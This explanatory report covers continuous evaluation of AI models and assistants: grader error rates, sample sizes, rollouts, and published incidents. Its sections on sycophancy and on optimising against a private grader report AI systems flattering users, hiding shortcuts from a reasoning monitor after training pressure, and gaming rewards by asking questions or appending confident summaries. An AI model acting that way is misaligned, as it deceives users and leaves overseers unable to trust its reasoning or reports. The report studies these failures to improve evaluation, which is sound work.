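Requiring every stored case to pass is also impractical, because a language model's replies vary between attempts. Suppose a good assistant passes each of the 200 cases 98% of the time. It would pass all 200 in one run less than 2% of the time, so this rule would block nearly every release. The shop can instead rerun each failed case several times and block the release only if the case keeps failing. The exception is a dangerous error, which blocks the release even if it happens only once.

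### Rerunning the suite and scoring live traffic

People often confuse the two halves of continuous evaluation, rerunning the fixed suite at every change and scoring live conversations every day, but they detect different problems:

| Problem | Fixed suite | Live scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt breaks the handling of a familiar request | Detects it before release, if a case covers it | Detects it after some customers have met it |
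| The courier's tracking service starts returning errors | Misses it, because the suite uses invented tracking data | Can detect it |
| Customers ask about a new product | Misses it until someone writes a case | Can detect it, if the grader recognises a bad answer |
| One conversation in 50,000 goes dangerously wrong | Can detect it, if someone wrote a case to provoke it | Would sample one about every 500 days at 100 conversations a day |
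| Replies omit something that no rubric mentions | Misses it | Misses it |

The shop should rerun the whole suite after a prompt change, not just the related cases, because a change that helps one task can harm another. In Commey's experiment, adding generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B raised its passes on a data-extraction task from 4 of 30 to 22 of 30, but lowered its passes on answering questions with citations from 26 of 30 to 9. A developer who tested only extraction would have released the change. With Llama 3 8B, the same rules slightly raised passes on the citation task, from 19 to 22. Both models are small and old, and the checks tested only for citation marks and expected words, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

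A new model can also break a prompt that worked with the old one. When Nubank moved an assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the assistant stopped looking up customer data before replying, because its prompt had never explicitly required this. Adding one instruction fixed the problem. Nubank therefore runs its full suite before every model change.

Rerunning a conversation is harder than rerunning a single question because the customer's recorded replies may not fit what a new version of the chatbot says. For example, the new version might ask for an order number where the old one asked for a photo. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how DoorDash simulates the customer instead. A language model extracts from a real transcript what happened, what the customer wanted and how the customer behaved. A second model then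 plays that customer, while a mock server supplies invented records and simulates refunds.

DoorDash compared 302 simulated conversations with 175 live ones and found that its assistant escalated 46% of the simulated ones and 44% of the live ones. With samples this small, the true escalation rate in simulation could be anywhere from about 7 points below the live rate to 11 points above it. Similar rates also don't prove that the assistant escalated the same kinds of conversation in both groups. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment with τ-bench, real people and simulated customers got different results, which is a reason to keep checking simulations against live conversations.

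However, the simulated conversations took five minutes to collect, while the live ones took seven hours. Warne and colleagues used this speed to try dozens of ways of summarising an order's history for the assistant, and reduced hallucinations in simulation by 90%. They report that the improvement carried over to live traffic, but give no figure.

### How many conversations are enough

Live scores go up and down by chance, so the shop needs to know how many conversations it takes to detect a real fall. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the pass rates in two periods. The number of conversations needed in each period is about

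*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values of *z* come from the normal distribution. For a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power), the values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

To detect a fall in the true pass rate from 70% to 60% with a grader that makes no mistakes, the shop needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 conversations per period. With the imperfect grader from the previous section, the same fall appears as a drop from 78.5% to 73%, and the shop needs about 949. With a grader that passed 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones, it would need about 3,580. Correcting the pass rates for the grader's errors doesn't reduce these numbers, because the correction increases the noise and the difference by the same factor.

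If the shop scores 5% of its traffic, or 100 conversations a day, it will need nine or ten days to collect 949. It would notice a sudden collapse much sooner, but a 10-point fall could go unnoticed for over a week.

Commey's guideline of 400 to 600 cases for detecting a 5-point change holds only when pass rates are high. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 432 cases per version, but detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,374. The formula also supports Anthropic's advice to start small. An early fix could plausibly raise the pass rate from 50% to 76%, and the shop has an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with 50 cases per version.

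These figures assume that the two groups contain different conversations. When the shop reruns its suite, it tests both versions on the same cases, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version passes 140 of 200 cases and the new one passes 130, because it breaks 14 and fixes 4. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples of cases, a gap this large would occur by chance about 29% of the time. But if breaking and fixing a case were equally likely, a split as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time.

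Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If the shop compares scores weekly for each of four graders, it runs 208 tests a year and should expect about ten alarms even if nothing changes. False alarms matter most where software acts on the score automatically. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system that suspends a model when its live score drops below a set level. If the shop set that level at 70% and scored 100 conversations a day, it would suspend an assistant that normally scores 78.5% by chance about one day in 50.

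### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

A new version that passes the suite goes to a small share of customers first, which limits the damage if the suite missed a problem. Nubank starts at 1%. Commey recommends 5% to 10% for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version immediately if quality drops.

That is long enough to catch severe faults but not always moderate ones. If the shop sends 10% of its traffic to a new version for two days, it gets 400 conversations with the new version and 3,600 with the old one. Its grader would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a drop in true quality from 70% to 60%. A third day would raise that chance to just over 80%.

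In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares outcomes, such as how many write again within a week. Both groups ask questions on the same days, so a faulty batch or a holiday affects them equally. This makes it much easier to tell whether the new version caused a difference than if the shop compared this month with last month.

The shop should also grade a sample of conversations from both groups. Customer outcomes reveal problems that no rubric covers, but they can also make the wrong behaviour look good. For example, an assistant that refunded every request would probably have pleased customers. Graders can detect that this breaks policy and help explain why one version did better. But they may also favour the new version because of its style, so people should label some conversations from each group.

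Outcome measures can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues point out that an assistant can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff. In Nubank's tests of an assistant for card deliveries, satisfaction rose by 37 points. The share of customers who needed no human help also rose, by 29 points, so passing on the hard cases can't explain the improvement.

Nubank also compared the card assistant's offline scores with its live results. Versions with lower failure rates on the stored cases tended to have happier customers, which suggests that the suite measured something customers cared about. However, the first version could only search help pages or transfer the customer, while later ones could track and reissue cards. Even a crude suite would have detected that difference, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the suite could identify the better of two similar versions.

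Many companies lack the traffic for A/B tests. At T-Tech, most of the smaller applications are too short-lived to collect enough requests, so the company relies mainly on its offline benchmarks. Live use still provided a check, as a few teams found that the new model couldn't handle their more complex agent tasks and switched back.

### Telling changed requests, systems and graders apart

If the grader's live pass rate falls from 78.5% in March to 73% in April, the customers' requests may have changed, the assistant may have got worse, or the grader may have become stricter.

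The shop should check the grader first, since the other checks rely on it. It keeps a frozen reference set of 200 old conversations, including the assistant's replies, and reruns the grader on them. In March the grader passed 157 of them. If it now passes 141, the grader has changed. Its results may also vary a little from run to run. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports this of graders at Airbnb. The shop should therefore measure the normal variation before it reacts to a difference of one or two passes.

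To prevent such changes, the shop keeps the grader's model version, prompt and settings fixed. When the provider retires that model, the shop runs the old and new graders side by side on the labelled conversations and calculates new error rates, so that the switch isn't mistaken for a change in quality.

If the grader hasn't changed, the shop compares the mix of requests:

| Request type | March share | March pass rate | April share | April pass rate |
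|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Returns | 30% | 75% | 30% | 75% |
| Faulty items | 20% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

More customers wrote about faulty items, which the assistant has always handled badly. To remove this effect, the shop applies March's shares to April's pass rates: 0.5 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 76%. About 3 of the 5.5 points come from the changed mix, and the remaining 2.5 come from worse results on order status. Applying April's shares to March's pass rates would give a slightly different split, with 3.5 points from the mix and 2 from order status. A request type that didn't exist in March has no March share, so the shop has to report it separately.

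The order-status questions may have become harder, for instance if more of them concern lost parcels. To find out, the shop reruns April's assistant on March's stored order-status requests and grades the replies. If the pass rate is lower than in March, the assistant has got worse. If it is the same, the traces should show whether the cause is harder questions or something the stored cases can't reproduce, such as errors in the courier's live data.

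Tsymboi and colleagues compared the mix of requests at T-Tech in two separate periods and found that no task type's share changed by more than about 3 percentage points. That supports using one benchmark for both periods, although requests within each type could still have become harder.

None of these checks would reveal a new fault that the grader can't recognise, so people still need to label some new conversations every month. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that the grader in one deployed ordering system caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed.

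### Turning an incident into a stored case

In May, a customer complains that the shop charged them for a replacement bottle because they hadn't returned the faulty one. The assistant had not mentioned that customers must return faulty items. A search of recent traces finds the same omission in dozens of conversations, most of which the grader had passed.

The shop contacts the affected customers, then turns the complaint into a stored test case. It adds a line to the rubric, "The reply says whether the customer must return the item," and checks the revised grader against human labels. The assistant should fail the case before the fix, which confirms that the case reproduces the problem, and pass it afterward.

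One case is not enough, because developers could fix the problem only for that exact wording. The shop adds versions about a kettle and a lamp, and another about an item too cheap to be worth returning. It hides a few of these from the developers until the final check.

Once the assistant reliably passes the new cases, they join the regression suite, the stored cases it should continue to pass. Anthropic separates these from harder cases that measure what the assistant can't yet do. The assistant should score close to 100% on the regression suite, so a drop is easy to notice. But that score doesn't estimate live quality, because the suite contains mostly old failures the shop has already fixed. The shop also has to update or delete cases whenever its policies change, or the assistant will lose points for following the new rules.

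### What it costs

Commey roughly estimates that 1,000 model-based verdicts cost $10 to $50. At that rate, scoring 100 conversations a day with four graders takes about 12,000 verdicts a month and costs $120 to $600. Scoring all 2,000 daily conversations would cost $2,400 to $12,000 a month, but the shop would collect 949 conversations in half a day instead of nearly ten days.

The fixed suite can cost more than live sampling. Running 200 cases three times each with four graders requires 2,400 verdicts, which cost $24 to $120. At 40 changes a month, that is $960 to $4,800, not including the cost of running the assistant and the simulated customers. The shop can save money by running a small selection of cases at each change and the whole suite only before a release.

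Human work is harder to reduce. Commey estimates that 200 new labels a month would cost at least $200, and more if each conversation needs an expert or several readers. Someone also has to investigate alarms, rewrite unclear cases and settle disagreements about policy. Girme and colleagues advise teams to plan for this work from the start and to expect evaluation to take a meaningful share of a project's effort.

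## What in-house evaluation has missed

A company can do all this work and still release a change that makes its product worse. OpenAI and Anthropic, which test their products far more heavily than most companies could afford to, have published detailed accounts of faults that got past their evaluations and reached customers. These accounts are the best available evidence of which faults get through, but they can't show how often such evaluations fail, because companies rarely write about the bad changes their tests stopped and can't write about faults that no one has noticed.

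### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

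The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B test results. Within two days of the full release, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

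OpenAI missed the model's sycophancy partly because of a gap in construct validity. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it, so good results were no evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

The A/B test failed for a different reason. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes but regret following it six months later, after the A/B test has ended.

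Accounts differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation of the same events. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone did call the new version too sycophantic, and management released it anyway because users came back more often. If that's right, a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI already had the warning and gave it less weight than the engagement figures.

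In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, written before that investigation, Lambert (2025) considers the episode an error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users. People who train model behaviour at several companies had told him that they weren't thinking about retention. He thinks researchers trust what they can measure, and that with so many measurements it's easy to assume they cover everything. Both explanations could be true, since the people training the model and the managers approving it may have had different aims.

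The Decoder adds that the March version OpenAI went back to also had sycophancy problems. An A/B test is unlikely to reveal such a fault, because it compares a new version with an old one and both may have it.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an incident in which the models stayed the same but the systems that ran them had three overlapping faults. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 25 August, a configuration error on other servers made models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A change released at about the same time exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

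Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to a small group. It admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

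This was a system gap, because the models could still do everything they had done in testing, but some customers reached them through faulty servers. Anthropic also points out that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a stray character, sees an error message and fixes it, it will still pass a test that scores only the final program, even though the customer waited longer.

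Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously "on true production systems". Those evaluations would cover the faulty servers, but they wouldn't necessarily have caught the routing fault early, because it affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Even if every misrouted reply had failed, a pass rate of 70% would have dropped only to 69.4%, and detecting a drop that small takes more than 100,000 graded replies in each period.

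The evaluators would have been much more likely to detect the problem if they had compared servers instead of days. If the pass rate was 70% on the correct servers and 50% on the wrong ones, about 90 graded replies from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This comparison requires every trace to record which server produced the reply, and someone has to think of grouping the results by server.

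The average also understates how many people a fault like this reaches. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message over the whole period. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In March 2026, users started complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. Willison (2026) noted that the problems were real but were in the harness rather than the models. Testing the models directly, even on production servers, would therefore have missed them.

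On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, which made the model think for less time before answering. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The evaluation detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it, which is a mistake about the criterion rather than the metric. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

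On 26 March, Anthropic changed its software to make sessions cheaper and faster to resume after an hour's break. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it kept deleting earlier reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

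The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, so a test that runs without a break could not trigger it, which is a task gap. There was also a system gap, because many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from the engineers trying to reproduce it, and they needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

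On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears with both models.

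The earlier tests seem to have missed the drop mainly because they covered too little. But even the right evaluation can easily miss a change this small. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a fall in the pass rate from, say, 70% to 67% takes about 3,755 independent runs of each version. If Anthropic meant 3% of the original rate, the fall would be to 67.9%, and detecting it would take about 7,600. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but a suite of 200 cases would still probably miss the drop.

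Outsiders have the same difficulty. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change must be about 13.8 points in a day's results, 4.8 in a week's or 2.3 in four weeks'. The length limit was in place for four days, in which the tracker would have run 200 tasks. With that many tasks, a change would have had to be about 7 points to be significant.

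Other sources of variation can also be larger than the effect being measured. When Anthropic ran the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on computing resources, the share of attempts that failed because of the test machines ranged from 5.8% under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits. An evaluator who changed both the machines and the prompt at once could easily blame the prompt for failures the machines caused, or miss harm the prompt had done.

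### Optimising against a private grader

Goodhart's law can affect a company's evaluations even when its tests are private. Privacy stops outside developers from tuning their models to the tests, but the company still selects for higher scores each time it keeps a change that raised its own grader's score.

Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning sometimes mentions a shortcut, meaning a way to pass the test without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share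 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair guide, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A grader that counted references to shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But the affected run was small, and no released model came from it.

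A private reward can also produce side effects that no test checks for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The cause was a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing those words. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to replies that didn't use the personality. OpenAI found the problem while investigating users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, because a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

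Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. That could help developers find those pressures sooner, if they know which trait to measure.

Optimising for the reactions of live users doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company Cursor trains its coding model on signals from its users. At one point the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could only penalise code the model had written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. This is probably true of code, where users soon find out if nothing works, but the users in OpenAI's A/B test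 seemed to like the sycophantic model.

A company that never trains a model can run into the same problem by editing prompts. In the earlier example, 70% of the shop's replies were good, and its grader passed 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, for an overall pass rate of 78.5%. Suppose the developers try dozens of prompts and keep one that makes the assistant end every reply with a confident summary of what it has done. The replies are no better, but the grader now passes 60% of the bad ones, so the pass rate rises to 84.5%.

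Correcting the pass rate with last month's error rates would make things worse. The formula would turn 84.5% into about 81%, so the shop would think true quality had risen by 11 points when it hadn't changed. The shop would have to label new replies, written with the new prompt, to discover that the grader was now passing more bad replies.

### Results that outsiders can't compare or check

Private results are also of little use to anyone else. If two shops each announce that their assistants handle 90% of requests correctly, a customer can't tell which assistant is better, because the shops used different requests, graders and standards. Neither shop can easily publish its test cases, because they may contain customers' details and because developers could then train models on them.

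Disputes about quality are hard to settle when test results are private. The day after Google unveiled Gemini 4 with impressive scores, Schoon (2026) reported that some people claimed the model did poorly in real use and that Google rejected those claims (*Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). More private results from Google or its critics wouldn't give an outsider much reason to believe either side.

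The company running an in-house evaluation usually profits from a good result. It can influence that result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the cases, decides which failures are serious and decides when to stop investigating. Companies are more likely to look for bugs in the grader after a disappointing score than after a flattering one. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, for example, Anthropic investigated and found bugs in the grader.

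Outsiders have to take a company's word even when its report is candid. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning from idle sessions to save money, and that reducing delays was an excuse. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that. But companies also lose customers when quality drops, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing details they could have withheld.

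### Possible remedies

Held-out cases, which the developers can't see while they work, protect against tuning to particular examples. This protection weakens as a team uses the cases to choose between versions, so the team needs to replace them regularly. Held-out cases wouldn't have helped OpenAI in April 2025 unless someone had thought to write some about sycophancy.

Rotating graders helps when a gain depends on one grader's weakness. The shop could use one grader during development and a model from another company to approve releases. If the second grader still passed only 40% of bad replies, the confident summaries would not have raised its scores. But different models often make the same mistakes, so the shop also needs evidence unaffected by persuasive wording, such as the payment record. In Google's training run, the solutions contained signs of shortcuts that the written reasoning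 no longer mentioned.

An outside audit deals most directly with the conflict of interest, especially if the auditor can choose the cases and publish the results without the company's approval. Such audits currently focus on severe risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot of "embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. An annual audit would also be too slow to catch everyday quality problems like the one from Anthropic's length limit, which was in place for only four days.

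User reports are the quickest outside check, and they helped expose all three incidents. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find the Claude Code faults. One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified.

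Users are better at noticing a problem than at explaining it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team told Laurenzo that one suspected change had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Users also complain when nothing has changed, which is why Anthropic was slow to act on complaints in both 2025 and 2026.

Some faults produce no complaints because nobody sees them happen. InfoQ quotes a user who said that someone working with Claude Code interactively can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated pipeline the damage may not show up until three tasks later. A company that runs such pipelines needs people to check a sample of the finished work.

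## When continuous evaluation takes the place of benchmarks, and when it does not

Many companies run AI products without any benchmark, even one of their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents that were in use or on trial in 2025. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) had no benchmark, which the paper defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The shop's 200 stored cases fit that definition, so these teams had no test suite like the shop's either. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product.

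The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One had experts label the answers from scratch, and four reused material such as logs and support tickets. Little public data exists in regulated fields, so teams there spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team adapts its voice agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no single set of tasks would suit all its clients.

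Pan and colleagues also ran an online survey. Of the 86 respondents who had a deployed agent, only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% used human review, 52% used model-based graders and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the true share using human review could be from about 57% to 86%.

Every interviewed team that used model-based graders also used human reviewers. The grader gave each reply a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring replies and a random sample of the rest. In the survey, 12 of the 16 respondents who used model-based graders also used human review, so four apparently did not.

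Lu and colleagues found even less automation when they surveyed 27 companies from a startup accelerator for AlphaEval. Seventeen of the companies had low confidence that a new model or prompt improved their product, and two had none. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging quality, and nine relied on a small set of examples inspected by hand. Only three had structured test sets with automated evaluation. In 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work.

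The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 worked in a similar way. Seventeen collected user feedback and 15 consulted experts, but only three used a language model as a grader. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the system out and judging whether its answers felt right.

All three samples are small and unrepresentative. Two came largely through the researchers' professional networks, and the third came from one accelerator. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

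LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, found similar use of human review but more use of test sets. About 52% of respondents' organisations ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. Among those with agents in production, 45% ran online evaluations and 23% did no evaluation. Of the organisations that did evaluate, 60% used human review and 53% used model-based graders. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so companies in general probably evaluate less than this.

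Giving up benchmarks therefore often means relying on staff and users to notice problems. Many companies haven't taken the further step of grading live traffic automatically, and some can't measure quality at all. In a survey of IT professionals, 62% used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*).

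Companies that test before release still let failures through. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 140 people. Of those whose organisations tested before release, 61% said that something had passed and then failed in front of customers within the past year. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the share at half in an earlier survey of 157 enterprises. The failure rate per release can be much lower than these yearly figures. A company that releases 40 changes a year has a 61% chance of at least one such failure if each release has a 2.3% chance of causing one.

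The August respondents seemed warier of automated approval than those a month earlier. Among organisations that deployed autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of production changes rose from 20% to 42%. Some of that rise may reflect who answered, because the two surveys reached different, self-selected groups.

### Scores that don't show what to fix

A team can have evaluation results and still not know how to improve its product. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners described this problem, which van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap".

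Sometimes the result is too vague to show what needs changing. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. In other cases the result is precise but its cause is unclear. A low score can come from the prompt, the model, its settings or the search that supplies it with documents. One participant said that the fault might lie in a combination of six components, and that finding it required a separate set of tests.

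Teams may also have no rule for when to act on a score. One participant's company measured groundedness, or how well the retrieved documents support an answer. "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" the participant asked. The developers had no plan beyond watching for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product.

Suppose 50 of the shop assistant's replies misstate the returns policy. A developer can rerun those cases with the correct help page pasted into the prompt. If 35 of the replies are now right, the search probably caused most of those 35 errors by failing to supply the page. In the other 15 cases, the assistant still answered incorrectly with the right page, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the model. The developer should also rerun all 50 cases unchanged, because some would pass on a second attempt by luck.

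Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This works when each fault has its own cause, but it can miss changes that help only in combination. For example, if the help pages a search returns are too short and the prompt tells the assistant to rely on the opening paragraph, fixing either problem alone may not improve the answers. Six settings with two options each have 64 combinations, too many to try by hand, so the developer needs traces to narrow down the likely causes.

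Many teams already have such traces. LangChain found that 62% of organisations could inspect the individual steps their agents took. But in *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 engineers by the investment firm Amplify Partners, most respondents said they adapted a model's behaviour by updating their prompts. Updating prompts would probably do little for the 35 cases in the returns example where the search was at fault.

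Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks may be a necessary response to how language models behave, not just a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Informal judgement does seem necessary for deciding what to measure, since someone has to notice that a chatbot is patronising before anyone can count how often it happens. It's less convincing for deciding whether a change helped. The interviews recorded what practitioners said they did, so they can't show whether vibe checks improved the products.

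### Conditions for replacing a benchmark

Continuous evaluation can take the place of a public benchmark if five conditions hold:

- enough traffic to reveal a change in quality
- failures that a person, a rule or a grader can recognise
- tolerable harm from failures that happen before anyone detects them
- enough human labels to calibrate the graders
- a decision that concerns only one product

More traffic shortens the time it takes to detect a problem, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people affected. In the earlier example, the shop needed 949 graded conversations for a good chance of detecting a fall in true quality from 70% to 60%. The number of extra bad replies that customers receive in the meantime is about

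extra bad replies = (graded conversations needed × fall in quality) / share of conversations graded

The shop grades 5% of its conversations, so this comes to 949 × 0.10 / 0.05, or about 1,900. A shop with ten times the traffic that also graded 5% would detect the fall in one day instead of nine or ten, but about 1,900 customers would still have received a bad reply because of it. Grading every conversation would cut the number to about 95.

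Whether 1,900 bad replies are tolerable depends on how much harm they cause. If the shop can fix each one for $5, the total cost is about $9,500. If one in 1,000 leads to an injury, about two people will be hurt before the shop notices that anything has changed.

The harm also continues until someone withdraws the faulty version. In a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, 36% of builders who had deployed agents faster than their teams could support them said they couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

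A company can reduce the harm from errors it detects late by limiting what the product can do. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates software failures and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy of their systems, or release the agent to their own staff first. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. These limits also mean that the agent saves less work.

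For continuous evaluation to replace benchmarks, failures have to be recognisable soon after they happen. Coding agents are unusually easy to check, because a program either runs and passes its tests or doesn't, though passing tests is only part of good code. By contrast, a team whose agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment learns of mistakes only from delayed consequences, such as financial losses or hold-ups in a patient's approval. Grading more of its traffic wouldn't help much unless the graders could recognise a bad application before the insurer replied.

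Human labels are necessary because a company can't tell how far to trust live scores without knowing the grader's error rates. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviewed published work on monitoring and found only nine sources that had evaluated their approach in live production. It describes as weak the evidence on whether model-based graders agree with users and experts, and whether they stay reliable as conditions change. Companies therefore have reason to test their own graders, although weak evidence doesn't show that graders usually fail.

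Continuous evaluation has its clearest advantage under the last condition, when the decision concerns one product. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a live application in the past year, 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. A new model can break a prompt written for the old one, as Nubank found when it moved to GPT-5. For this reason, the software company Box now tests models and harnesses together.

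### Decisions that still need a shared test

A company choosing from dozens of models can't adapt its product to each one, so it has to narrow the choice first. At least six of van der Maden and colleagues' participants used public leaderboards or benchmarks to do this, although none ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate their product. One participant who used leaderboards this way also called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product itself. These views are consistent because a benchmark can rule out weak models without distinguishing between the best ones.

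Comparing suppliers also requires a shared test, which can be private. If two companies want to sell the shop a support assistant, the shop can test both assistants on the same 200 secret cases with the same graders. Small buyers may lack the staff to do this, and public leaderboards are often a poor substitute because they test few complete products on the same tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that 11 of the 13 agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had results on only one benchmark.

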